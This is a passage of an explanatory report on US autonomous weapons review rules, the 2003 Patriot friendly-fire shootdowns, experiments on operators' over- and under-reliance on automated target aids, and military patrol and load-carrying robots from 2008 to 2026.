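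Defenders of the directive have a good answer to the charge that weapons could gain autonomy without the review it requires. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, so a modification that takes target selection away from the operator triggers the senior review even if it is only a software update. After officials approve an autonomous weapon, a later version needs a new review if it falls outside what they originally approved. Several small changes could therefore require a new review together, even if none would have required one alone. Officials must also document why they treat a weapon as exempt.

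Testing is another safeguard. After an update, testers have to look for new operating states, which are roughly what a system is doing at a given moment, such as driving, waiting or tracking a target. If the update changes which state can follow another, they may have to test the whole system again. These checks should catch dangerous combinations, such as a robot that loses its signal while tracking a target and drives home with its gun still live.

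The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of functions. A robot with ten automatic functions has 45 pairs that might interact, and an eleventh function adds ten more. The 2023 directive largely lets the director of operational testing decide how much to retest. It does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so a robot may have had its driving functions for years before the directive covers it. Once the robot was armed, testers would have to examine all those functions together with the weapon.

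The bigger gap is that a semi-autonomous weapon has no senior approval to compare later changes with. Each upgrade may pass its tests and leave the weapon in the same category, so senior officials never have to consider how much of the operator's work has been automated. If separate networked software sends the robot its targets, upgrading that software could change the operator's job without changing the robot.

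Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of how an army chooses to use them. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission but wait for an operator's decision before attacking. The directive partly addresses this by requiring review of any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. However, a weapon's exemption depends on whether its makers *intend* it to work autonomously, and their intentions can change faster than the hardware. Commanders must not use an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval, but in wartime compliance depends largely on their restraint.

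Breaking Defense reports that, as of 2019, no weapon had needed to go through the senior review. The prospect of review may have kept developers from automating target selection, or the threshold may have been so high that they could automate for years without reaching it. The record fits either explanation. The text supports the critics more on this point, because it has a strong check on the last step but no comparable check on the accumulation of earlier ones. Doubts among officers held SWORDS back much more than any rule on autonomy did.

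### Pressure to revise the rules in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI, though it also calls for systems that people can monitor and correct. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with gradual change, but they would cover the policy, not the functions each weapon has accumulated.

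A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried rewrite of the autonomous weapons policy. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also questioned whether anyone had sufficiently analysed the risks to American troops.

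The 2023 directive allows the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The separate testing requirements still apply, which matters because Fahey blamed an urgent request for the poor engineering of SWORDS. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation.

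In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The bill would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds.

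The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such a record in 2007, officials could have checked whether SWORDS moved again after its certification, and what exactly had moved.

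## Experiments on trusting an imperfect aid too much or too little

Few soldiers relied on SWORDS, so it cannot show what happens when a crew lets a machine identify targets. The usual military example is Patriot, a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

Although Patriot is not a ground robot, its crew oversees a machine that identifies targets and can fire at them, much as the operator of an armed robot with automatic targeting would. The Patriot crew watches radar tracks, not video, and may have only seconds to act, while a robot's operator can usually stop the vehicle and look again.

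### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at very high altitude. Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace, where mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed when upgrades allowed Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

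The first shootdown happened on 22 March 2003, near the Iraq-Kuwait border, when Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired in what it believed was self-defence. *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) names the two men killed aboard the Tornado as Kevin Main and David Williams. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's faulty transponder, a device that answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. Central Command also found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

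Commanders then had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, SpaceNews reported. The pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired at it.

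The second look failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White.

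Central Command's version, in a news report held by the AI Incident Database, differs only in that the battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and the air defence headquarters then made the same mistake. Nobody on the ground knowingly shot at an aircraft in either version.

### Over-reliance and other failures

The Defense Science Board (2005) found three weaknesses. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share a picture of the sky, so a battery could be largely on its own. Patriot's operating method was also wrong for the war in Iraq. It was mostly automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Patriot faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 allied flights.

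The Board recommended giving operators more control. But it judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" because units had engaged all nine missiles and none had caused damage. Hawley thinks a large salvo would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot.

Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army, which became overconfident after 1991, cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports his account. Control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". A general who later asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned of this kind of failure in an unpublished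 paper in 1992.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot accidents to support a different explanation, which stresses how the military buys systems and develops their software. It also covers the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, after which the Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. Patriot fits this pattern too, because it had an automatic mode only because Safeguard already had one, and the Army worked out the crew's role in that mode much later.

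The Tornado shootdown is a better example of automation bias than the F/A-18 shootdown, because the missile crew acted on the machine's wrong classification. In the F/A-18 case, the officer who gave the order either did not know or did not remember that "ready" would mean "fire"; he had not decided to trust the machine's judgement. A more sceptical officer could have made the same mistake, and a clear display of the mode might have helped more than a warning about over-reliance. The Army's board of inquiry nevertheless recommended reprimanding the officer, because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

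Patriot became the standard case partly because few others are as well documented. An automated weapon killed allied airmen, official investigators published findings, and a specialist had predicted the problem. CSET uses Army and Navy air defence as one of its three case studies, alongside Tesla's driver assistance and airliners. However, two accidents cannot show how often people over-rely on machines, or how often crews accepted a correct classification.

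### Why most alarms can be false

Patriot wrongly engaged only about one aircraft for every 20,000 allied flights, but those errors accounted for two of the 11 times it fired at a supposed missile. As with bomb detectors, when real threats are rare, false alarms make up a large share of all alarms.

Take an aid that catches 95% of threats and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless objects, in a place where 1 object in 100 is a threat. For every 2,000 objects, the results on average are:

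| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless objects | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 118 | 1,882 | 2,000 |

Only 19 of the 118 alarms are real, or about 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(threat | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

An operator who always agrees with the aid finds 19 of the 20 threats but also treats 99 harmless objects as threats. In bomb disposal, that means about five unnecessary operations for every real bomb. With an armed robot, it could mean firing at five harmless people or vehicles for every real enemy.

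Another operator may easily learn to ignore the alarms, since about one operator in six would hear ten false alarms before the first real one. If this operator then finds nothing by eye, all 20 threats get through. Yet this operator is right about 1,980 of the 2,000 objects, or 99%, while the operator who always agreed with the aid was right about only 95%. Someone who judges the aid by how often it is right could therefore reasonably decide that it is worse than having no aid. That decision is bad only because a missed bomb does so much more harm than a false alarm.

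It is better to treat an alarm as a reason to look again. If an operator checks each alarm and correctly judges nine out of ten real threats and nine out of ten false alarms, about 17 real threats and 10 false alarms remain, so 63% of the remaining alarms are real. But this works only if the operator's mistakes are independent of the aid's. An operator who looks at the same blurred image, and half expects to see a weapon because the software has marked one, will tend to repeat the aid's mistakes.

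The absence of an alarm is much more informative. Only one of the 1,882 unmarked objects is a threat, so an operator has little reason to search them all and is therefore likely to miss that one.

A single reliability figure does not show any of this. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, describes a common rule of thumb from earlier meta-analyses that aids help when they are right more than about 70% of the time and get in the way when they are right less often. Monfort warns that this threshold is an average over very different studies and needs more testing before anyone applies it to target search. The aid in the example is right 95% of the time, well above the threshold, but most of its alarms are false, and a broken aid that never sounded would be right 99% of the time.

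### Spotting soldiers and identifying friends

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues ran a series of experiments using a task that closely resembles a robot operator's work with software that marks targets. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at nearby Fort Sill and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid also gave an answer for each slide.

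In experiments with nearly 275 students, published in 2002, participants tended to rely on themselves. They rated automated aids more highly than human ones, but were more likely to ignore an automated aid that would have helped them. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people expect automation to be almost perfect, so an error lowers their opinion of a machine more than it would their opinion of a person, whom they expect to make mistakes.

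*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies of how students' opinion of the aid changed. Students at first thought the aid trustworthy, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, students trusted and relied on it more, whether or not that trust was warranted.

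This last finding complicates the common advice to explain AI systems to their users. An explanation helps if operators learn from it when to doubt the aid. A technician who knows that a detector confuses bushes with crouching people can check any bush it marks and accept its other marks. If the explanation only makes errors seem understandable, it raises trust without helping the operator find them.

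*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001) describes devices that identify friends by sending a microwave or laser signal at a possible target. If the target's equipment replies, the target is a friend. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose equipment is broken.

The chance that someone who fails to reply is a friend depends on the proportion of friends to enemies in the area. Suppose one friendly soldier in ten has a broken transponder. Among 50 enemies and 50 friends, 55 people will fail to reply, and 5 of them, or 9%, will be friends. Among 10 enemies and 90 friends, 19 people will fail to reply, and 9 of them, or 47%, will be friends. The device is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second, a soldier who fires whenever there is no reply will fire at a friend almost half the time.

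In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people could make this sort of adjustment. In a simulation, 24 participants identified targets with and without an aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants what it was. They measured response bias, which is how readily a person calls an uncertain target an enemy, as distinct from how well the person can tell friend from enemy.

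In signal detection theory, the mathematics behind this measure, a soldier should compare how well the image fits an enemy with how well it fits a friend. If both kinds of mistake were equally costly, the soldier should fire when the ratio of the two is greater than the number of friends among the non-repliers divided by the number of enemies. In the first example above, that threshold is 5/50, or 0.1, so the soldier should fire unless the image fits a friend at least ten times better. In the second it is 9/10, so the image itself has to settle the matter. (Killing a comrade is normally the worse mistake, which should raise both thresholds.)

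Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias more appropriately than those who did not. The researchers concluded that users should know how reliable such a system is. In the laboratory, the researchers could state the exact figure because they had set it themselves. An army would have to estimate it, and the estimate would become wrong as soon as transponders began to fail more often or more friendly troops arrived.

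Other studies support the view that a reliability figure can affect people's actions as well as their opinions. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, people shot at targets with a rifle and an identification aid that was right 100% or 60% of the time. Reliability had a large effect on how many friendly targets they shot, though its size depended on how clearly they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many enemies they missed. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had people look for mines in sonar images and told only some of them when the aid's false alarm rate changed. The rate had a significant effect among those who had not been told.

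People may also pay attention to the wrong thing. In an experiment by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, linked to the US Naval Research Laboratory, participants seemed to respond only to how often the alarm went off, not to how the automation behaved. The researchers thought this was because the rewards were simple and there was no explicit penalty for trusting the automation. A soldier would face much worse consequences for wrongly trusting a real detector, and might watch it more closely.

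### Following a faulty robot

The Fort Sill students trusted a good aid too little. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues found people trusting a robot too much. A robot led each of 26 participants along a corridor to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room first. Later the corridor filled with artificial smoke and a fire alarm sounded. The robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, pointed people towards an exit they had not seen and away from the door they had come in through.

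All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go wrong minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, most people did not leave by the door they knew, even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out.

It is less clear that participants in the main experiment were foolish to follow the robot. They had just heard an alarm go off in an unfamiliar building, and a machine labelled as an emergency guide was pointing to an exit. Guiding people to a meeting room is also a different task from guiding them to a fire exit. Some people may have suspected that the fire was part of the experiment, or assumed that the university would keep them safe. Following the robot's directions to the dark room is harder to excuse, but only a few people took part in that test.

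The two sets of results may reflect the participants' confidence in themselves more than a general tendency to trust or distrust machines. The students at Cameron could look at a slide and form their own opinion. The people in the smoky corridor had little time and no practice at evacuating the building. Bomb disposal technicians are usually more like the students, because they know their job and can take their time. An operator who has to identify a figure on a poor video link while under attack is more like the people in the corridor.

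A robot's advice can also influence a decision to kill. In two simulations reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell by about 20%.

Uninformative advice can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, a random adviser disputes half of all answers, and the person switches on 60% of the disputed ones. The undisputed answers are still 70% right, but only 46% of the disputed ones end up right, because the person has abandoned more right answers than wrong ones. Overall accuracy falls from 70% to 58%.

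Participants were less willing to change their minds about a civilian than about an enemy, so advice to hold fire influenced them more than advice to shoot. They were also less confident in their mistaken answers and quicker to abandon them. Both tendencies limit the harm, though a soldier who wrongly holds fire may die as a result.

### A little knowledge of AI

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the autonomous weapons policy, and Lauren Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). The sample had 1,000 people from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

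After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten harder rounds. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features were hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The suggestions were randomly right or wrong.

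Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after 20% of the AI's suggestions. The figure was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They measured background by combining a short quiz, how much people had heard about AI, and their experience of using it or writing code. They explain the pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident and those who know more recognise its limits.

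As expected, participants with less self-confidence also changed their answers more often. Those who got all five practice rounds wrong did so after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The survey's description of the AI had a smaller effect. People changed their answers only about two percentage points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested.

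These percentages look low partly because the adviser often agreed with the participant. Its suggestions were right or wrong at random, so it should have disagreed only about half the time. If almost nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people changed their answers in nearly half of all disagreements.

Changing an answer can be reasonable, however. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that knowledge of AI improved people's judgement as well as changing how often they switched. Among those who did badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that were correct rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

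The top end of the curve is also based on relatively few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the background scale, where the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of 9,016 got full marks on the quiz. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that reliance rises with a little knowledge than that it falls among experts. The rise may matter more for an army, since a one-day introduction to AI could leave soldiers more willing to accept its advice but no better at judging it.

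### What trust ratings predict

Many researchers have asked people how much they trust a robot. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) combined the results of such studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. Of the 29 studies they collected, only 10 were suitable for analysing correlations and 11 for analysing experiments. The robot's characteristics, above all its performance, had the strongest association with trust. The environment had a moderate association, and they found little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered.

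The average correlation between these factors and trust was 0.26, so a typical factor accounted for about 7% of the differences in people's trust. In the experiments, changing a factor shifted trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues updated the analysis in 2021 with many more studies and found significant influences in all three groups of factors, including people's characteristics. The earlier result probably reflected how few studies had looked at those characteristics.

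This suggests that designers can increase trust more by making a robot work better than by making it look friendly. But a meta-analysis of trust cannot show how much people will rely on a robot, and a recent US Army study found a particularly wide gap between trust and reliance.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes, with four tasks to do at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring a system and handling communications. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and the system also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was right 70% of the time in some trials and 90% in others.

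The aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation. Nor did its reliability. The task mattered much more:

| Task | Trials in which aviators chose to hand it over |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 |
| Communications | 25 of 68 |
| Monitoring a system | 24 of 68 |

The aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Using the automation improved their scores by about one point for every extra 10% of the time it was on, but it did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation.

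With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. Five minutes is also a short time to notice that a system is wrong 30% of the time rather than 10%, especially while doing three other jobs. Still, the result suggests that asking soldiers whether they trust a new robot may not predict how they will use it. Even if they answer honestly, they may use it mainly when they are busy.

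In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people searching for undersea threats, participants used the aid sensibly, but it did not help them detect more threats when they were alert. Fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms. Their trust in the aid also fell with fatigue, use of the aid, or both.

Other researchers are trying to estimate trust without asking participants about it. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), participants use an aid that looks for troops in satellite data and is right 67% or 84% of the time. They can accept its answer or review the evidence. This choice is a measure of reliance, and it resembles the one a robot operator would face when software marks a target.

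### Students, surveys and soldiers under fire

A student loses nothing by missing a soldier on a slide, but a real operator's mistake may kill someone. It is hard to predict whether these stakes would make operators rely on an aid more or less. Fear of missing a threat could make a soldier accept every alarm, and fear of killing a civilian could make the same soldier refuse to act on any. The robot that gave random advice still influenced people's pretend decisions to kill, which suggests that taking a task seriously doesn't protect people from bad advice, but nobody in those experiments was in danger.

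Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public as subjects by arguing that junior personnel, not senior officials, would identify aircraft with a decision aid, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from other adults at this task. This argument is reasonable for someone in their first week but much less convincing for a trained operator, because Horowitz and Kahn also found that people who are better at the task rely less on advice.

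Surveys of other groups fill only part of the gap. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak and colleagues (2017) compared young adults, military personnel and older adults, but asked about consumer technology. Soldiers' opinions of such technology are poor evidence of what they would do with an armed robot.

Rare threats are even harder to reproduce. At one threat per 100 objects, a participant would have to examine 2,000 objects to see 20 threats. At Patriot's ratio in Iraq, 20 missiles would appear among about 90,000 friendly flights. Experimenters therefore have a strong reason to make threats more common. Doing so makes a larger share of alarms real and spares participants the long hours of boredom that the general described, so these experiments probably underestimate how quickly people learn to ignore a detector and how easily they miss a threat it fails to mark.

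Laboratory experiments also leave out how an institution shapes its operators' trust. The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the software, had them repeat drills and moved them to other jobs before they became really proficient, whereas participants in an experiment form their own opinion of an aid over an hour of trials. Experiments can show that knowing an aid's error rate helps people rely on it sensibly, but not whether an army will measure that rate or tell its soldiers.

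Tests with real crews avoid some of these problems, even without an enemy. After 2003 the Army changed Patriot training to teach crews to question the system's classifications, but did not make it much longer. Hawley reports that in later tests of new software, crews still had incidents like those in Iraq, particularly when the test departed from the script and they faced a situation they had not practised.

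## Robots that patrol, follow and carry, 2008 to 2026

A bomb disposal robot rarely travels more than a few hundred metres, so its operator can steer it all the way. Steering by hand makes less sense for a vehicle that patrols a fence all night or carries an infantry platoon's packs on a 20-mile march. Armies wanted these larger robots to drive themselves, and by 2012 several could do so in demonstrations. But outside Ukraine, armies bought few of them, and soldiers still steered some of those by hand.

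### How the driving modes work

| Mode | What a person supplies | What the vehicle has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Following a recorded path | A complete route | Its own position and how far it has strayed |
| Following a leader | A person or vehicle to follow | Where the leader is, or has been |
| Driving between waypoints | A few points, perhaps far apart | A drivable route from one to the next |
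| Avoiding obstacles | Nothing | What it cannot safely cross |

Retro-traverse brings a bomb disposal robot back by driving its recorded path in reverse. A patrol vehicle follows a path stored in advance. If somebody has already driven that path, the ground was passable at least once. The vehicle repeatedly compares its position with the nearest point on the path and steers to close the gap.

A following vehicle can detect its leader with its own sensors, or the leader can transmit its position. *Command and Control for Mixed Manned and Unmanned Security Forces*, by Carroll, Gilbreath and colleagues, describes a US Navy laboratory's demonstration of the second method in 2003. A guard's truck reported its satellite coordinates, and a robot drove to each of them in turn. This keeps the robot from driving into the wall when the truck turns the corner of a building, as it would if it steered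 straight at the truck.

In a convoy, small errors can add up. Suppose each of nine robotic trucks follows the truck directly ahead but strays 20 centimetres to the right of it. The last truck will be 1.8 metres off the leader's path, which could put its wheels in a ditch. If all nine follow the lead truck's path instead, each will be only 20 centimetres off.

Waypoints leave more to the software, because the vehicle may have to cross ground between them that nobody has driven. One common method is to divide a map into small squares, give each a penalty and look for the route with the lowest total. If the penalty is 1 per metre for short grass and 3 for tall grass, which might hide a rock, then 50 metres straight through tall grass adds up to 150. A 90-metre detour over short grass adds up to 90, so the vehicle takes the detour.

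Obstacle avoidance can run alongside all three other modes, slowing the vehicle, stopping it or steering it around obstacles.

### Why open country is harder than roads

On a road, software can usually assume that the surface is firm and that anything sticking up from it is an obstacle. Neither assumption is safe in a field, where the ground may be soft and a vehicle can drive through tall grass. Some obstacles, such as ditches, are also below the surface rather than above it.

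Speed makes ditches much more dangerous. A vehicle at speed *v* that takes time *t* to recognise an obstacle and brakes at rate *a* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. If it recognises the obstacle in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared on loose ground, it needs about 8 metres at 20 kilometres per hour and 26 metres at 40.

The sensor therefore has to detect the ditch from further away, where less of it is visible. A sensor at height *h* and distance *d* from a ditch of width *w* can see only the top *hw*/*d* of the far side. If the sensor is 2 metres up and the ditch is 1 metre wide, 25 centimetres of the far side are visible from 8 metres, but only about 8 centimetres from 26 metres. On rough ground, a strip that thin could easily look like a shadow or a tuft of grass.

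General Dynamics developed the US Army's Autonomous Navigation System to drive as many as 13 types of vehicle. According to *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the system could avoid obstacles and follow a lead vehicle over varied terrain at moderate speeds, but not at the higher speeds the Army required. When the Army cancelled it in 2011, about 90% of the hardware and 75% of the software were complete. The unfinished software included functions for driving faster and for safely following a soldier on foot.

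Rough ground is also harder for small vehicles than for large ones. *Squad Mission Equipment Transport (SMET)* (Massey, 2016) compares the Stryker, a crewed armoured vehicle that can climb an 18-inch kerb, with a small wheeled carrier that may struggle with a six-inch rock. Massey managed a carrier programme at the American company HDT and drew on seven evaluations by soldiers. At Fort Bliss in Texas, soldiers tested nearly a dozen carriers from several companies over two months, and every type rolled over.

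A stationary vehicle tips sideways on a slope when its centre of gravity passes over the lower wheels or track. The tangent of the slope angle at which this happens is half the vehicle's width divided by the height of its centre of gravity. A carrier 1.2 metres wide with its centre of gravity 0.7 metres up tips at about 41 degrees. If soldiers pile on packs until the centre of gravity is at 1 metre, it tips at about 31 degrees. A driver on board would feel the lean, but the soldiers at Fort Bliss were steering from outside, sometimes through night vision goggles. Massey wanted the software to slow the vehicle and warn the operator when the vehicle was about to tip.

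### Patrols at depots and borders

A military depot is much easier for a robot to patrol than open country because it has fixed roads and few surprises. The Mobile Detection Assessment Response System, or MDARS, was a joint US Army and Navy project to patrol depots, with one robot for warehouses and another for outdoors. In the original design, the control software repeatedly picked a destination at random and sent the robot there along a set path. If the robot found an intruder or another problem, the software assigned the robot to a guard, who took over at a control station. When the guard released the robot, it went back to patrolling.

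Carroll and colleagues, who worked on the software, wrote that one guard could oversee up to 255 robots and sensors, but this limit was theoretical. If 255 robots each needed five minutes of the guard's attention during an eight-hour shift, the guard would have more than 21 hours of work.

People who tried the system asked for options between doing everything themselves and leaving the robot to wander, though they did not reject automatic driving. They could drive a robot with a joystick or send it to a set location, but they wanted to give it tasks as they would a human guard, such as patrolling one area on Tuesday night and checking the stock in another after midnight. A military policeman compared the robot to a police dog, which can guard a gate or go ahead of its handlers into an unexplored area. The engineers added scripted missions and duty rosters. They also added a portable controller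 so a team on the spot could take over from the dispatcher.

The indoor robot failed for more ordinary reasons. The project began in 1988, and the Army suspended it in 2003, the same year that the maker of the robot's base closed down. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Allegation Concerning the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System Program* (2006) describes weak management and a development contract that grew from $1.7 million to about $4 million. General Dynamics, the main contractor, ran most of the tests on the robot's base, and the Inspector General thought the Army should have used an independent tester. The Army disputed the findings but formally ended the indoor project.

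The outdoor robot took longer to develop but reached a working base. *Autonomous system protects airfield*, published by CJTF-HOA, the US military command for the Horn of Africa, describes it patrolling an airfield in Djibouti. Operators gave it a plan, and it drove the route by itself. When it found an intruder, the operator turned on a spotlight, spoke through a loudspeaker and told the base's operations centre, which could send a team. The intruders included people, camels, donkeys and hyenas, so someone had to check what it had found before raising the alarm. Both people quoted worked for a contractor, so their praise is weak evidence that soldiers trusted the robot.

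Israel began testing the Guardium, an unarmed patrol vehicle for its border with Gaza, in 2008. DefenceTalk's *Israel Touts Unmanned Ground Vehicle Operations* (2012), a reprint of an Israeli defence ministry text, quotes the unit's chief mechanic as saying that at first the vehicle "broke down constantly" and often needed rescuing. At that stage the unit needed combat soldiers who were also mechanics. By 2012 it needed only one mechanic, which is better evidence of reliability than the text's claim that the system ran flawlessly.

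The Guardium could drive itself, but operators in a control room drove it with a steering wheel, pedals and joysticks, according to the Israeli military's website (IDF, 2012). They took a four-month course and worked six-hour shifts without a break from the screen. Automatic driving would have removed only part of this work, because they still had to watch the cameras for footprints, tunnels and people near the fence. The unit found the vehicle most useful beside an infantry patrol, where it drove closer to the fence than the soldiers and gave them another view.

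Operators drove its replacement, the Border Patroller, by remote control. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF expects UGVs, robots to play ever greater roles in combat* reported in 2015 that it was a converted Ford truck that the army could arm. The later Jaguar drives itself. IDF's *Jaguar* describes it as semi-autonomous and lists an automated driving system and "advanced fire capabilities" among its features. The National Interest's *Israel’s Newest High-Tech Border Guard* reports that the army expected the Jaguar to take over routine patrols and free a battalion from guarding the barrier. Replacing patrols is a much larger change than giving an infantry patrol another view, even if the driving software does the same job in both cases.

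### Carriers for the infantry

American infantry often carry between 60 and 120 pounds each, according to the U.S. Army's *New SMET will take the load off Infantry Soldiers*. The Army first tried to lighten that load in combat with Lockheed Martin's Squad Mission Support System, or SMSS, an 11-foot vehicle that carried half a ton. A person could drive it from on board, steer it remotely or supervise while it drove itself, according to Seffers in *Load-Carrying Robot Deploys to Afghanistan*. It could follow a person by recognising their three-dimensional shape, or drive along a trail of satellite waypoints.

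Four SMSS vehicles spent about three months with troops in Afghanistan. StrategyPage's *Mechanical Mule Makes Itself Sort Of Useful* (2012) reports that soldiers with combat experience found them too noisy for patrols, which were most of what the infantry did in the field. The account is second-hand, but the complaint is easy to believe. Better software would not have helped, because the noise would have alerted everyone nearby to the patrol however well the vehicle followed a soldier.

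Noise was again a problem in Massey's evaluations of smaller carriers. People could hear the diesel carriers from 800 metres, so soldiers stopped them a kilometre short of the objective and unloaded. Battery-powered carriers were much quieter but could travel only about 10 miles across country, compared with 60 for diesel. Half of the carriers were breaking down on each mission by the end of the Fort Bliss exercise.

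Soldiers still thought the carriers were worth having. When two carriers hauled a platoon's packs, water and ammunition, everyone arrived fresh. Soldiers also valued the electricity, because a carrier could run a radio and a battery charger through the whole mission.

Massey gives the most direct evidence of what soldiers thought about automatic driving: "They do not trust autonomy. They want full, hands-on control." The soldiers also insisted that the controls should need very little attention, because the operator would have another job to do. These demands conflict, since steering by hand takes attention. The soldiers found a carrier too distracting for a squad, so they suggested keeping two at the rear of each platoon, with armed versions under the company commander.

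The soldiers' distrust of autonomy suited Massey's argument, because he was selling a carrier and wanted the Army to buy a simple vehicle first and add autonomy later as a kit. But he also admitted failures in every company's vehicles, including his own, which makes him more believable. The carriers all ran from simple hand controllers, so the soldiers' distrust may have come more from their general view of autonomy than from a following mode that had failed them.

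HDT built a kit that let its carrier follow a person, and tested it successfully at Fort Benning. The kit needed thermal and colour cameras, a laser scanner, satellite positioning, radio ranging and inertial sensors before the Army's testers would accept it as a basis for safety certification. In 2016 it cost more than the carrier itself, though Massey expected the price to halve within five years.

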